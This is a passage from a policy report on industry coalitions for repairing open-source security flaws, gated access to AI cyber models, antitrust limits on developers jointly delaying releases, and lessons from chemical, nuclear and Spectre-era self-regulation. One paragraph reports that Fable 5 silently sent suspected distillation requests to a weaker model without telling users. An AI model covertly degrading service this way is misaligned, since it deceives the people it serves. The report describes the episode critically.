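| OSERA | The Fintech Open Source Foundation | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Gold Eagle | The US government | Unclear, though it is aimed partly at American infrastructure companies | Unclear | It uses existing federal resources, and any fees are unclear |

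### The dispute over consent and deadlines

Akrites' promise to act as "maintainer of last resort" started an argument on the oss-security list, in a discussion that began with changes to how GNOME, a desktop system for Linux, tracks security problems. Someone had written that projects which reject truthful reports put their users at risk. On 31 July Eli Schwartz, of the Linux distribution Gentoo, replied that the Linux Foundation's corporate backers were the ones putting users at risk.

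Schwartz had heard that if a project did not fix its software "fast enough", Akrites would declare itself the maintainer and publish its own version. He thought the companies should instead have given volunteers the financial support they had lacked for 20 years. Yves-Alexis Perez (2026), of the Linux distribution Debian, quoted the message and asked where Akrites had announced this.

David Wheeler (2026) answered that the announced plan was narrower, with Akrites stepping in only where an important package had no active maintainer and otherwise returning fixes to the original project on its maintainers' terms. Wheeler works for the Linux Foundation but not on Akrites, and said he was not speaking for it.

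His reply addresses the claim that Akrites would take over a project for being slow, but not how Akrites will decide that a maintainer is inactive. Curl's team stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month but was still active. A volunteer who has not answered an email for six months is harder to classify. The answer could affect many projects, since Chainguard expects at least half to need a backstop, partly because many maintainers are burned out or unreachable. If Akrites counted all of those projects as abandoned, it would routinely be doing maintenance that was meant as a last resort.

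Emily Shepherd (2026) objected that a project's licence still applies when nobody maintains the project. A licence may let others publish modified code but forbid them to use the project's name, and she cited the licence of the tool pkgconfig as an example. Open-source licences generally allow modified versions, so her objection is strongest against publishing one as if it were the original.

Programs usually fetch updates by package name, so if Akrites published a repaired image library under a new name, users would have to notice it and switch. If it kept the old name, many users would get the fix automatically, but so would anyone who had chosen to trust only the original author. Akrites could ask maintainers to name a successor in advance, though that would not help with maintainers who have already disappeared.

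Wheeler's reply also does not settle whether sponsors may set deadlines for volunteers who are still active. Akrites has not publicly explained what happens when a member has its own deadline. If Anthropic sent the image flaw to Akrites and then published it under its planned 30-day deadline, the shared embargo would end even if the volunteers had not agreed to that date. To keep its promise to work on maintainers' terms, Akrites would need its members to give up their separate deadlines for flaws they submit.

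Another person on the list worried that Akrites would duplicate the private list for Linux distributions. This concern has a better answer, because that list is used after a project has confirmed and fixed a flaw, to give distributions time to prepare their packages, while Akrites covers the earlier work as well. Perron agreed with this description and wrote that his team was already looking at how to work with the distributions. Whether the two overlap will depend on whether Akrites uses the existing list for advance warnings or creates another one.

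### Several single points of contact

Lightwell, Athena, Akrites, OSERA and Gold Eagle appeared within about two months. OpenAI started Patch the Planet in the same period, and NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Red Hat treats as part of the same strategy as Lightwell. SecurityWeek's *Linux Foundation Unveils New Open Source Security Project Akrites* noted that Akrites came less than two weeks after Athena and had many of the same members. The Linux Foundation did not mention Athena in its announcement, even though Chainguard had already said it would work with the foundation on a shared response team.

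JPMorganChase, for example, belongs to Akrites and Athena, was an early user of Lightwell and has access to Anthropic's models through Glasswing. If its engineers found the image flaw, they could report it to any of the three repair programmes, or to the volunteers themselves. Because there is no public rule about which to choose, another bank might choose differently, and two teams would then start writing patches for the same flaw.

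Even so, several programmes are better than none. If eight companies found the image flaw and each wrote to the volunteers, the volunteers would receive eight reports. If the companies were spread across four programmes that did not share their findings with each other, and stopped writing to the volunteers directly, the volunteers would receive four. If all four programmes passed their findings to Akrites, the volunteers would receive one.

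The programmes have taken some steps towards that last arrangement. Athena hands its findings to Akrites, and *Patching the Commons* lists Lightwell and Glasswing among Akrites' sources. The programmes also do partly different jobs. Akrites works on original projects, Lightwell repairs old versions and Athena arranges temporary protection. If they kept to those roles, a flaw could pass from one to the next with little duplicated work.

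Every handover takes time and adds people who know about an undisclosed flaw. The schedules have also not matched so far, since Chainguard expected the first group of fixes to start moving upstream with Akrites in July, while Akrites did not expect to open its platform until September. The two may have handled some fixes by hand in the meantime. If not, Athena's members could have had repaired software for two months or more before the original projects heard about the flaws.

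Secrecy also makes it difficult for the two teams to check for duplicate findings. To find out whether Athena already has the image flaw, Akrites would have to reveal something about it, which its strictest label forbids by default. The teams could exchange only the name of the library and the affected function. This would catch many duplicates without explaining how to attack anything, though it would still tell the other team where to look.

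Government systems are changing separately. On 17 September CISA replaced VINCE with its own newer system, VINCE-NT, for the reports it receives, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation*. Only a month earlier, Akrites had planned to build on VINCE. The systems may still be able to exchange cases, but somebody has to build and maintain the connection. Gold Eagle will also need a connection to avoid sending volunteers flaws that Akrites has already reported.

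The competing business models may be harder to reconcile than the software. Lorenc warned at Akrites' launch that uncoordinated fixes would produce different patches and separate versions of the same software. His company, Chainguard, sells early access to repaired versions, as does Red Hat. Mehran Farimani, who runs the security company RapidFort, also warned at the launch against fragmenting open source "behind proprietary walls". All three companies support Akrites. Each can sincerely want a single fix in the original project, but Chainguard and Red Hat earn money from customers who don't want to wait for it.

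## Who is left out of a coalition, and who profits from belonging?

Customers of Red Hat and Chainguard pay to get repaired software before everyone else. Restricting access to a model also gives some organisations an early start, but the developer chooses which ones. The eleven launch partners that Anthropic named for Project Glasswing in April 2026 were all American, and most were among the largest companies in their fields.

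Anthropic did not publish a full list of members, as Tech Brew pointed out, so outsiders cannot tell how many hospitals, small firms or independent researchers were among the other 40 or so. Healthcare was better represented in the group that joined in June, and individuals could apply from October.

### The cyber agency that had to wait

In April, Axios reported that CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, was not part of Glasswing and had no access to Mythos Preview, while the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications, was already using it.

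*Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 10 June that technology leaders at federal agencies had no clear direction on how to get or use Mythos. *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that CISA received full access around that time, about nine weeks after the launch. By early July, CISA staff were scanning government code for bugs, and two unnamed sources told Reuters that the staff had already found a large number of them (*US cyber agency is using Anthropic's Mythos to audit government code*).

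It is unclear whether Anthropic left CISA out or the government failed to arrange access. Anthropic and the government were in a dispute at the time. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, after the company refused to remove safeguards against using its AI for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and a judge blocked the label in March. The National Security Agency still used Mythos, so the dispute did not make government access impossible.

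CISA's delay in getting the model is weak evidence that government would control access better than a company, because the White House was slow to tell its own agencies what to do with the model. Still, a coalition that gave public bodies a say might have admitted CISA sooner.

### Users in other countries

Organisations outside the United States can also lose access after they have been approved. A White House order issued on 12 June barred only foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but Anthropic found it too complicated to apply the rule to some customers and not others, so it suspended both models for everyone. Two weeks later, *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (Moon, 2026) reported that selected organisations were getting Mythos back.

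The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that the order showed other countries how much they depend on American decisions and might push them towards Chinese models. A foreign power company could reduce this risk by also getting approval from a developer outside the United States.

### How early access can strengthen large companies

Madhavi Singh, writing for ProMarket, a competition-policy site at the University of Chicago, argues that Glasswing gives its members a commercial advantage. Google, for example, can use Mythos to find and fix flaws in its browser while smaller browser makers cannot. When similar models become public, attackers will find more flaws in the smaller companies' products, and customers may switch to Google's. CrowdStrike gets a similar lead over smaller security firms. Singh also worries that the members' shared practices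 could become standards that newcomers struggle to meet.

The Stimson Center is more concerned about who decides. It argues that gated releases and export controls concentrate power in a few companies and government agencies, and draw money and attention away from making systems easier to defend. In the same period, the Trump administration proposed cutting CISA's 2027 budget by $700 million. The center concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos because it was the first model of its kind, but objects to making restriction the normal policy.

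Safeguards can also protect the developer's own business. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, the model's filters covered distillation, the training of a smaller model on a larger one's answers. Distillation can spread dangerous skills, but it also helps competitors build cheaper products. When a request looked like distillation, Anthropic sent it to a weaker model without telling the user. AI researchers objected, and two days after the release Anthropic apologised and began telling users when their requests were redirected.

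Anthropic also gains from the coalition, since members become paying customers and their names help advertise the model. Several members have other interests in AI developers.

| Glasswing partner | Interest in AI developers | Possible gain from early access |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Invests in Anthropic and sells its models through Amazon's cloud | A safer cloud and a stronger product to sell |
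| Google | Competes with Anthropic through Gemini, and also invests in it | Safer products and a close look at a rival's model |
| Microsoft | Part-owner of OpenAI | Safer products and a close look at a model that competes with OpenAI's |
| CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks | Sell security products that can include AI models | A lead over smaller security firms |

According to *The "Safety" Cartel*, in the newsletter aicentral, Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI, and Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to Amazon's earnings in the first quarter of 2026. But a stake does not always predict what a company will do. The June shutdown followed Amazon's warning to White House officials about a way around Fable's safeguards. That warning cost Amazon sales of a model it offers and hurt a company it partly owns.

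These conflicts of interest do limited damage in Glasswing, because members have no vote on releases. They would matter more in a multi-vendor programme whose members could vote. If Microsoft could vote to hold back an Anthropic model, it would be voting on a competitor to a company in which it owns a large share. As the newsletter observes, a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a rival's product reaches the market. A programme could reduce these conflicts by making members disclose their stakes and barring them from votes on competitors' models. But with so many cross-holdings, few large companies might be eligible to vote.

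### Should the most widely used systems come first?

A developer can defend a short list of partners by saying that the most widely used systems should be repaired first. Suppose it has time to help only one browser maker this month. If the work takes equally long, helping to repair a browser with 3 billion users protects a thousand times as many people as helping to repair one with 3 million.

That reasoning fits most of the launch partners. Apple, Google and Microsoft make the operating systems on most phones and computers, Amazon runs much of the world's cloud computing, and the Linux Foundation supports software that all of them use. The reasoning fits JPMorganChase less well, because a flaw in the bank's software mainly affects the bank and its customers. Singh notes that Meta and Oracle were missing, although both make software that huge numbers of people rely on. Curl is also very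 widely used, but Daniel Stenberg never got to run the model himself.

Firms that Anthropic had not chosen could not apply for direct access to Mythos until October, and the order of repair does not explain that delay, even where the order was right. OpenAI's larger programme offered these firms another route in the meantime. A second developer with different admission rules may therefore do more for excluded firms than membership of the first developer's coalition would.

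Nobody appears to have measured whether Glasswing's members won customers because of their early access. A developer could reduce any such advantage by publishing its selection criteria and by scanning smaller companies' products, as Anthropic now scans some open-source projects.

### Why a safety agreement can break competition law

A developer that delays its own model is making an ordinary business decision, but it may be breaking US law if it agrees with its rivals to delay. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and an agreement to delay a product keeps it from customers who would otherwise have had a choice of sellers.

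Courts usually treat agreements between rivals to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output as automatically illegal, under the per se rule. Once a plaintiff proves that such an agreement existed, the companies cannot defend it by showing that they meant well or that it did some good. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, asking whether the benefits to competition outweigh the harm.

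Safety does not fit easily into that comparison. A society of professional engineers once barred its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978. One of the unnamed experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the case may prevent courts from weighing safety against lost competition. The Chamber is a business lobby, but the concern does not depend on its politics. Developers would do better to argue that their agreement improves the product, or that customers would not buy it without common rules. Courts have accepted something like the second argument for sports leagues, whose teams cannot play each other without agreeing on the rules.

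Much safety cooperation avoids antitrust problems because it does not limit what anyone sells. In 2014 the US antitrust agencies said that companies could normally share technical information about cyber threats, and a 2015 law exempted such sharing from antitrust rules. One developer can therefore warn another about a stolen account or a new way around safeguards with fairly little risk. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that talks about release dates, capabilities or the pace of development are riskier, since companies compete on these.

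Security warnings and commercial plans can easily come up in the same meeting. "This prompt gets past our filter" is a security warning, but adding "We'll fix it before our launch on 5 June, at $25 per million tokens" gives a rival the date and price of a new product. Companies can reduce this risk by sending only engineers to such meetings, having a lawyer present and keeping launch plans off the agenda.

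Singh suspects that Glasswing itself may break Section 1, because its members share information and outsiders cannot get the model. Her argument about outsiders would be strongest if the members had agreed among themselves to keep competitors out, but Anthropic apparently chose the members, and a company can usually decide whom to supply. The members' exchange of information about flaws also resembles the sharing that the authorities approved in 2014. Her argument about information sharing would be much stronger if partners used the coalition to compare product plans.

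In the European Union, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements that have the object or effect of restricting competition. Its examples include limits on production and technical development. It also covers concerted practices, in which companies coordinate without a formal agreement. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that a senior European Commission official emphasised this in March, in connection with software that sets prices.

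Companies can defend a restriction under Article 101 if they prove four things. The agreement must improve production or distribution or promote technical or economic progress, and consumers must get a fair share of the benefit. The restriction must also be necessary and must leave real competition in the market. This defence is available even for agreements that American courts would condemn outright. It is uncertain how far companies could count benefits to people who never buy the models, such as patients of a hospital that criminals would otherwise have attacked.

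### Three developers wait 90 days

Suppose the three developers that sell most of the strongest AI models have each built one that can break into bank systems. They want to hold these models back for 90 days while banks fix their software. The legal risk depends on how the developers arrive at the delay.

The table applies the analysis in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) to this example. Felstead considered four versions of a scheme in which developers pause work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities.

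| How the delay comes about | Risk under American law | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer sees the danger and decides alone to wait | Low | There is no agreement |
| The three agree with one another to wait | High | A court may treat it as a limit on output and condemn it outright |
| Each signs a contract with the same auditor, and if one model fails its test, all three wait | Still considerable | An independent test gives the developers a better defence, but one company's result stops its rivals' sales |
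| A law requires all three to wait | None for obeying it | The government has made the decision |

The developers could try to make their agreement safer by opening it to any company that wants to join. This would address the complaint that the agreement shuts out small rivals, but not the complaint that it limits output. It may even strengthen the second complaint, because if every developer joined, customers would have no supplier outside the agreement.

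An outside trigger would help more. If an independent laboratory sets the test in advance and has no discretion over the result, the developers can show that they did not choose the delay to suit their sales. But they would still have agreed to stop selling when a rival's model fails. A safer design would give each developer the laboratory's findings about its own model and leave it free to ignore them, though one developer could then release its model and put those that held back at a disadvantage.

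A fixed end date reduces the harm from a delay and makes the delay easier to defend as necessary. A delay that ends after 90 days unless new tests justify another looks more like a safety measure than one that lasts until everyone feels comfortable. But a price-fixing agreement is illegal however short it is, and an end date would not make the delay legal either if a court treated it as a plain limit on output.

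Government supervision could change the result completely, depending on its form. If officials merely attend the meetings, the agreement is no more lawful than before. A letter from the Department of Justice saying it does not plan to sue removes the most immediate danger, but the department can reverse its position and customers can still sue. Felstead also mentions section 708 of the Defense Production Act, under which the president can organise voluntary agreements for national defence. Participants may have a defence against competition claims.

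Private claims could be expensive because American courts normally triple the damages. If 200,000 customers would have paid $100 a month for one of these models, and each valued it at $120 a month, a three-month delay would cost them $60 each, or $12 million in total. A court could then order the developers to pay $36 million. Customers would struggle to prove what an unreleased model was worth to them, but the developers would still have to pay lawyers.

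The developers could reasonably argue that a court should weigh the agreement's effects if it had an outside trigger, a fixed end, open membership and a favourable letter from the Department of Justice. Without a law, they could not be sure that a court would do so. For now, competition law favours single-developer control, because a company that decides alone when to release its model takes much less legal risk than three that decide together.

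### Felstead's proposed remedies

Felstead thinks most safety cooperation is probably lawful already, including sharing incident reports and testing one another's models. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025. Felstead worries that companies will avoid closer cooperation because they cannot predict what a court or regulator would say. He proposes four remedies, which would help with different problems.

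- Congress could extend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which protects joint research. Companies that notify the authorities of a joint project can avoid triple damages, and courts judge the project by its effects. The law does not cover agreements to restrict sales, so Felstead suggests adding a narrow exception for safety pauses that are open to scrutiny and limited in time. This is the only one of the four written specifically to protect the 90-day agreement.
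- Congress could pass an exemption for sharing information about dangerous models, based on the 2015 cybersecurity law. Felstead favours a draft by the Law Reform Institute. It would protect warnings between developers, but probably not an agreement on release dates.
- The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could replace their guidelines on cooperation between rivals, which they withdrew in December 2024. The old version treated a collaboration as safe if its members had no more than 20% of the market. The leading AI developers would probably exceed that, so new guidelines would need a section on AI safety.
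- Developers could ask the Department of Justice to review a specific plan. It can say that it does not intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it won't say. Felstead suspects that fear of the last answer has put companies off.

A review is the most practical first step because it needs no new law. Singh also recommends one for Glasswing, and notes that the department answered quickly when medical suppliers wanted to cooperate during the COVID-19 pandemic. The developers in the example could describe their 90-day plan and change it if officials objected. But neither a review nor new guidelines would stop customers or state governments from suing.

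Felstead's proposals are weakest on who decides what counts as safety. A small AI company could fairly complain if its three largest competitors defined the danger, chose the auditor and then received legal protection. Felstead calls for outside review in his pause exception but does not say who should carry it out.

### What officials and courts did in 2026

The two agencies took comments on new guidelines from February to May. By July they had not published a replacement.

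The question became more urgent on 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down. He wrote that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". FTC chair Andrew Ferguson responded three days later that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He stressed this was his personal opinion, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver and said his company had already been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks.

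Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to letting a few commercially aligned companies write the rules behind a waiver. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse. Gomez has an interest too, since Cohere competes with the companies that would benefit, but small firms were outside the April coalition and have some reason to expect the same again.

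On 18 September, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in California. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, and they want to represent other subscribers across the country. Their evidence includes approving replies posted by the other companies' leaders on the day of Amodei's essay. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), they accept that each company is free to slow down on its own.

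Public statements of support are fairly weak evidence of an agreement, because rivals can share an opinion without promising each other anything. The plaintiffs would have a stronger case if records of the private safety talks showed that companies had exchanged commitments about what to release and when. The suit could discourage such talks even if it fails.

Stanley Woodward, a senior Justice Department official, said in September that any leading AI developer with a concern could have a meeting, and the department was reportedly considering guidance. Most of the experts the Chamber consulted in November opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance. The department published AI guidance on 3 December, but *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (STL.News, 2026) describes it as advice to prosecutors on judging a company's internal controls. Officials still appear not to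 have said whether rival developers may agree to delay a dangerous model.

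## What does the record of earlier industry programmes show?

Competition law also limited earlier attempts by companies to police themselves. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, note that it often restricts how far companies in an industry can penalise one another for breaking a joint agreement. They studied Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's safety and environmental code, which relied on persuasion. Nuclear power companies had set up a much stricter programme ten years before it. More recently, software companies have had to coordinate a secret repair across a whole industry and pay for code they had all used for free.

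### Responsible Care and the free-rider problem

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of every chemical company. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Industry polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another.

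A shared reputation encourages free-riding, which means enjoying a common benefit while leaving others to pay for it. Suppose an industry has 100 companies of equal size, and one of them can spend $1 million on a clean-up that improves the industry's reputation by $3 million. The industry makes a net gain of $2 million, but the company's own share of the benefit is only $30,000, so it does better to wait for someone else to act. A company with 40% of the industry's sales would get $1.2 million of the benefit and might pay for the clean-up alone. King and Lenox therefore expected large and famous companies to take part most often, and those companies did take part more than others.

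The industry's trade association launched Responsible Care in 1989 and made it a condition of membership, but companies could decline to join. Nash, who has compared the environmental codes of several trade associations, observes that non-members still enjoy many of the benefits of an association's work, including its lobbying.

Members promised to follow ten principles and more than 100 management practices. The code specified which activities to carry out but not how much pollution to cut. A company could meet the waste-reduction requirement by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result, with no outside check. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members, but by the time of King and Lenox's 2000 study, it had never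 expelled anyone for failing to meet the code.

A code like this can attract the wrong companies, a problem economists call adverse selection. A heavy polluter gains more than a clean company from a label that makes all members look alike, because the label may satisfy regulators, customers or a court after an accident. Members may also be tempted to make less effort after joining, when outsiders have stopped looking closely, which is known as moral hazard. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, treats adverse selection, moral hazard and free-riding as the main obstacles to self-regulation. An AI developer with careless customer checks would have a similar reason to want a shared safety label.

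### Did the code reduce pollution?

King and Lenox used the reports on toxic emissions that American factories must file with the government. Their data covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals, and then estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit in its part of the industry:

expected emissions = α + β₁s + β₂s²

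Here s is the plant's size, based on its number of employees, and the other terms are estimated separately for each sector and year. A plant that emits more than expected is dirty for its type, even if its total emissions are small.

In 1990, 130 of the companies belonged to the programme. Companies that were dirtier than similar ones were more likely to be members, as the theory of adverse selection predicts. But most of these companies had probably belonged to the trade association before the code existed, so they had not joined to use the code to disguise their pollution. King and Lenox found no evidence of dirty companies joining in large numbers after 1990, or of clean ones leaving.

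The members then improved more slowly than non-members. After 1990, non-members increased their yearly reduction in emissions by about 11 percentage points, while members increased theirs by about 2. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so members did become cleaner, but only slightly faster than before the code.

Such a comparison is hard to interpret because companies chose whether to belong. If members had older plants that were harder to clean, they would have improved slowly with or without the code. King and Lenox therefore compared each company with its own record, which removes any difference between companies that stays the same over time. In this comparison, members' improvement still did not speed up after 1990. King and Lenox also tested whether companies changed after joining or leaving, but few had done either, and the result was not statistically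 significant. They concluded that the code had not helped, but were cautious about claiming that it had done harm. They also suggested that the programme may have drawn outsiders' attention to non-members and pushed those companies to clean up.

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger dealt in another way with the problem that companies choose whether to join. A company joins with all its plants, so some plants end up in the programme for reasons that have nothing to do with them. For example, pressure from neighbours of a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join, which would also bring in its plant in Louisiana. That pressure should have no direct effect on pollution in Louisiana, so any change there is more likely to come from the programme. Statisticians call such a factor an instrument. For companies with a single plant, the researchers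 used other instruments, such as whether the company had belonged to the trade association before 1989.

In a simple comparison of 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001, members produced about 20% more toxic air pollution per employee than similar non-members. When the analysis used instrumental variables, the difference fell to between 3% and 5%, too small to distinguish from zero. Most of the apparent harm therefore came from the kind of company that belonged. The likely effect of membership was between a 2% reduction in pollution and a 12% increase. The programme clearly reduced pollution in only about 1% of the members' yearly plant records.

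Their final estimates, published in 2013 and based on 3,278 plants, were worse for Responsible Care. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, while the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year. The change from the earlier version suggests that the exact size of the effect depends heavily on the sample and the method, but neither version found that the code reduced pollution on average. The method would also fail if a company such as Dow used what it learned at a plant in New Jersey to clean up one in Louisiana, though statistical checks gave no sign of this.

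The same two researchers found a much better result for accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013). They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%, which would mean about 1.3 accidents instead of 4.3. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the reduction was only 0.66 per 100 plants, but even that saved an estimated $180 million a year.

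A likely reason for the difference is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and may kill its own staff, while most of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. A voluntary code can help companies do what they already have good reason to do. This is a bad sign for voluntary codes on releasing cyber models, because the developers would bear little of the harm from a mistake.

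### Outside checks were not enough on their own

The chemical association eventually introduced independent inspections. According to an article from the Tuck School of Business, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King's research with Lenox helped bring about the reform of Responsible Care. The article lists three features of programmes that work: pressure from government or campaign groups, impartial checks on members, and a forum for changing the rules.

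From 2005 every member had to obtain certification from an outside body. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members with non-members at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. They found that certification had no detectable effect on emissions on average. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents.

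Certification was the obvious fix for a programme whose members assessed themselves, but it had no measurable effect, though these results cannot rule out a small benefit. An auditor can confirm that a company has a procedure for reducing waste even if the company has not reduced any. AI developers could have the same problem if they hired auditors to check that each company had a release policy, because the important question is whether a particular model is safe to release.

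### Why peer inspection worked better in nuclear power

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Before the end of that year, American power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. About three decades later, INPO was inspecting 104 reactors run by 26 companies every 24 months, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. Its teams include experienced operators from other companies, who can recognise a badly run control room.

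*Hostages of Each Other*, by Rees, is the best-known account of how INPO changed the industry. The title refers to the companies' shared exposure, since another serious accident at any plant could have turned the public and the government against all of them, however well they ran their own plants. They also shared the financial risk, because the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear liability, requires the owners of other reactors to help pay for a major accident. Devanney, a pro-nuclear blogger, calls this arrangement a "suicide pact".

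INPO gives each plant a confidential rating and presents the ratings at a private meeting of the companies' chief executives. The head of a badly rated company therefore faces the people whose companies would share the cost of an accident at one of its plants. Pressure from 25 colleagues is harder for a chief executive to ignore than a critical report is for a plant manager.

The ratings also affect what companies pay for insurance. Devanney writes that a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance. Membership is legally voluntary, but a company that left would struggle to stay in business. A chemical company that left Responsible Care lost little more than a logo and a seat at meetings.

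Finally, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can order a plant to close. King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, report that INPO had twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the NRC, which ordered a shutdown in one case. They quote Rees, who called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO could usually settle matters privately because companies knew the NRC might act if they were not settled.

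The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows why INPO needed that help. INPO criticised the plant's management for years without much result while the plant was earning money. In March 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. Peer pressure succeeded only after the shutdown, when INPO told the owner's board of directors that senior management was to blame, and the company's two top executives left in 1988.

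Nuclear companies also had less to lose by helping one another than AI developers do. Many sold electricity in separate areas at prices set by regulators, so they could explain how they had prevented a pump failure without the risk of losing customers to each other. AI developers sell similar products to the same customers, and a developer that explains how its filter works may help a rival build a better one.

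It is hard to say how much of the improvement in nuclear safety came from INPO. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that in concentrated industries nearly all companies tend to join a programme at the same time, which leaves no outsiders for comparison. The government also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. Rees had good evidence about how INPO worked, but he could not observe the same industry without it.

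INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. Lochbaum (2008) argues that INPO's standards are higher than the government's, so any plant that falls below the government's has already fallen below INPO's. If INPO had enforced its standards, he says, it would have corrected the problem at Davis-Besse before the plant fell below the government's. He makes the same criticism of INPO over the long shutdown at the D. C. Cook plant in Michigan. These failures show that chief executives can overlook a bad plant even when they share the risk.

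World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* presented the nuclear industry as a model of self-regulation when INPO's leaders described their work to the commission investigating the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. The commission wanted oil companies to do more to police themselves, but as a supplement to government oversight. Self-regulation and government oversight still work side by side in nuclear power. For example, INPO helped prepare the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026).

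### The Spectre and Meltdown embargo

Whereas chemical and nuclear companies had to sustain their efforts for decades, technology companies in 2017 had to keep flaws in most of the world's computers secret for seven months while they repaired them. The flaws, later named Spectre and Meltdown, were in the design of the processors and could let a malicious program read data that belonged to others.

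Jann Horn, a researcher at Google, reported them to the chip makers Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. Other research teams found them independently later that year. Google extended its usual 90-day deadline twice, finally to 9 January 2018, because chip makers, operating-system developers and cloud companies all had to change their products. This made the planned embargo 222 days long.

The companies decided among themselves who needed to know about the flaws. Microsoft, Apple, Amazon and several large Linux distributors heard in time to prepare. FreeBSD, a smaller operating system, heard only in late December, and OpenBSD, another small one, received no warning. Many smaller cloud companies learned of the flaws from the news, and some hurriedly began sharing advice with one another.

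Nobody told the US government in advance either. The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2018 that Intel had informed some customers, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, before the government. Intel later told Congress that it had seen no sign of attacks using the flaws. Google left it to the chip makers to decide whether to tell governments. Each company followed its usual practice, so the officials responsible for protecting government computers started work on the day the public found out.

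The companies also left out the coordination centre CERT/CC. Its first public notice advised people to replace their processors, a mistake that an early warning would have prevented. CERT/CC soon changed the advice to installing updates.

Secrecy also hindered the repairs. The Linux kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman complained in 2018 that Intel had not allowed the distributors Red Hat, SUSE and Canonical to work together. Each therefore had to prepare its own fix for the same problem. Debian, which many companies use as the basis for their systems, was not included.

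The secret came out because Linux developers did their part of the repair in public. In late 2017 people noticed them rushing through a large change to the kernel that slowed computers down. The developers had presented it as a general security improvement. Then, on 26 December, an AMD engineer proposed leaving AMD's chips out of the change and explained what sort of attack they were safe from, which gave outsiders a strong hint about the flaw. The Register, a technology news site, described the problem on 2 January. Google and the others published the next day, six days early. Some users had no fix yet, and Intel soon had to tell customers to stop installing one of its updates because it made computers restart.

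In 2019 the kernel's developers published a procedure for handling hardware flaws that are still secret. Developers from competing companies can work on the same fix over an encrypted mailing list and ask for other experts to join. Hardware companies have used similar coordination for later processor flaws. Kroah-Hartman thought Intel had already become much better at working with the community by August 2018, when the next major flaws of this type became public.

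This coalition kept its secret fairly well. Large companies that compete fiercely stayed quiet for about seven months, probably because a leak would have exposed each company's customers. But the coalition did badly by those it left out, who could not object because they did not know what was happening. Akrites' strictest confidentiality rule also limits each case to a small team, so it too could leave people out and unable to object when it repairs software that volunteers develop in public.

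### Heartbleed and the Core Infrastructure Initiative

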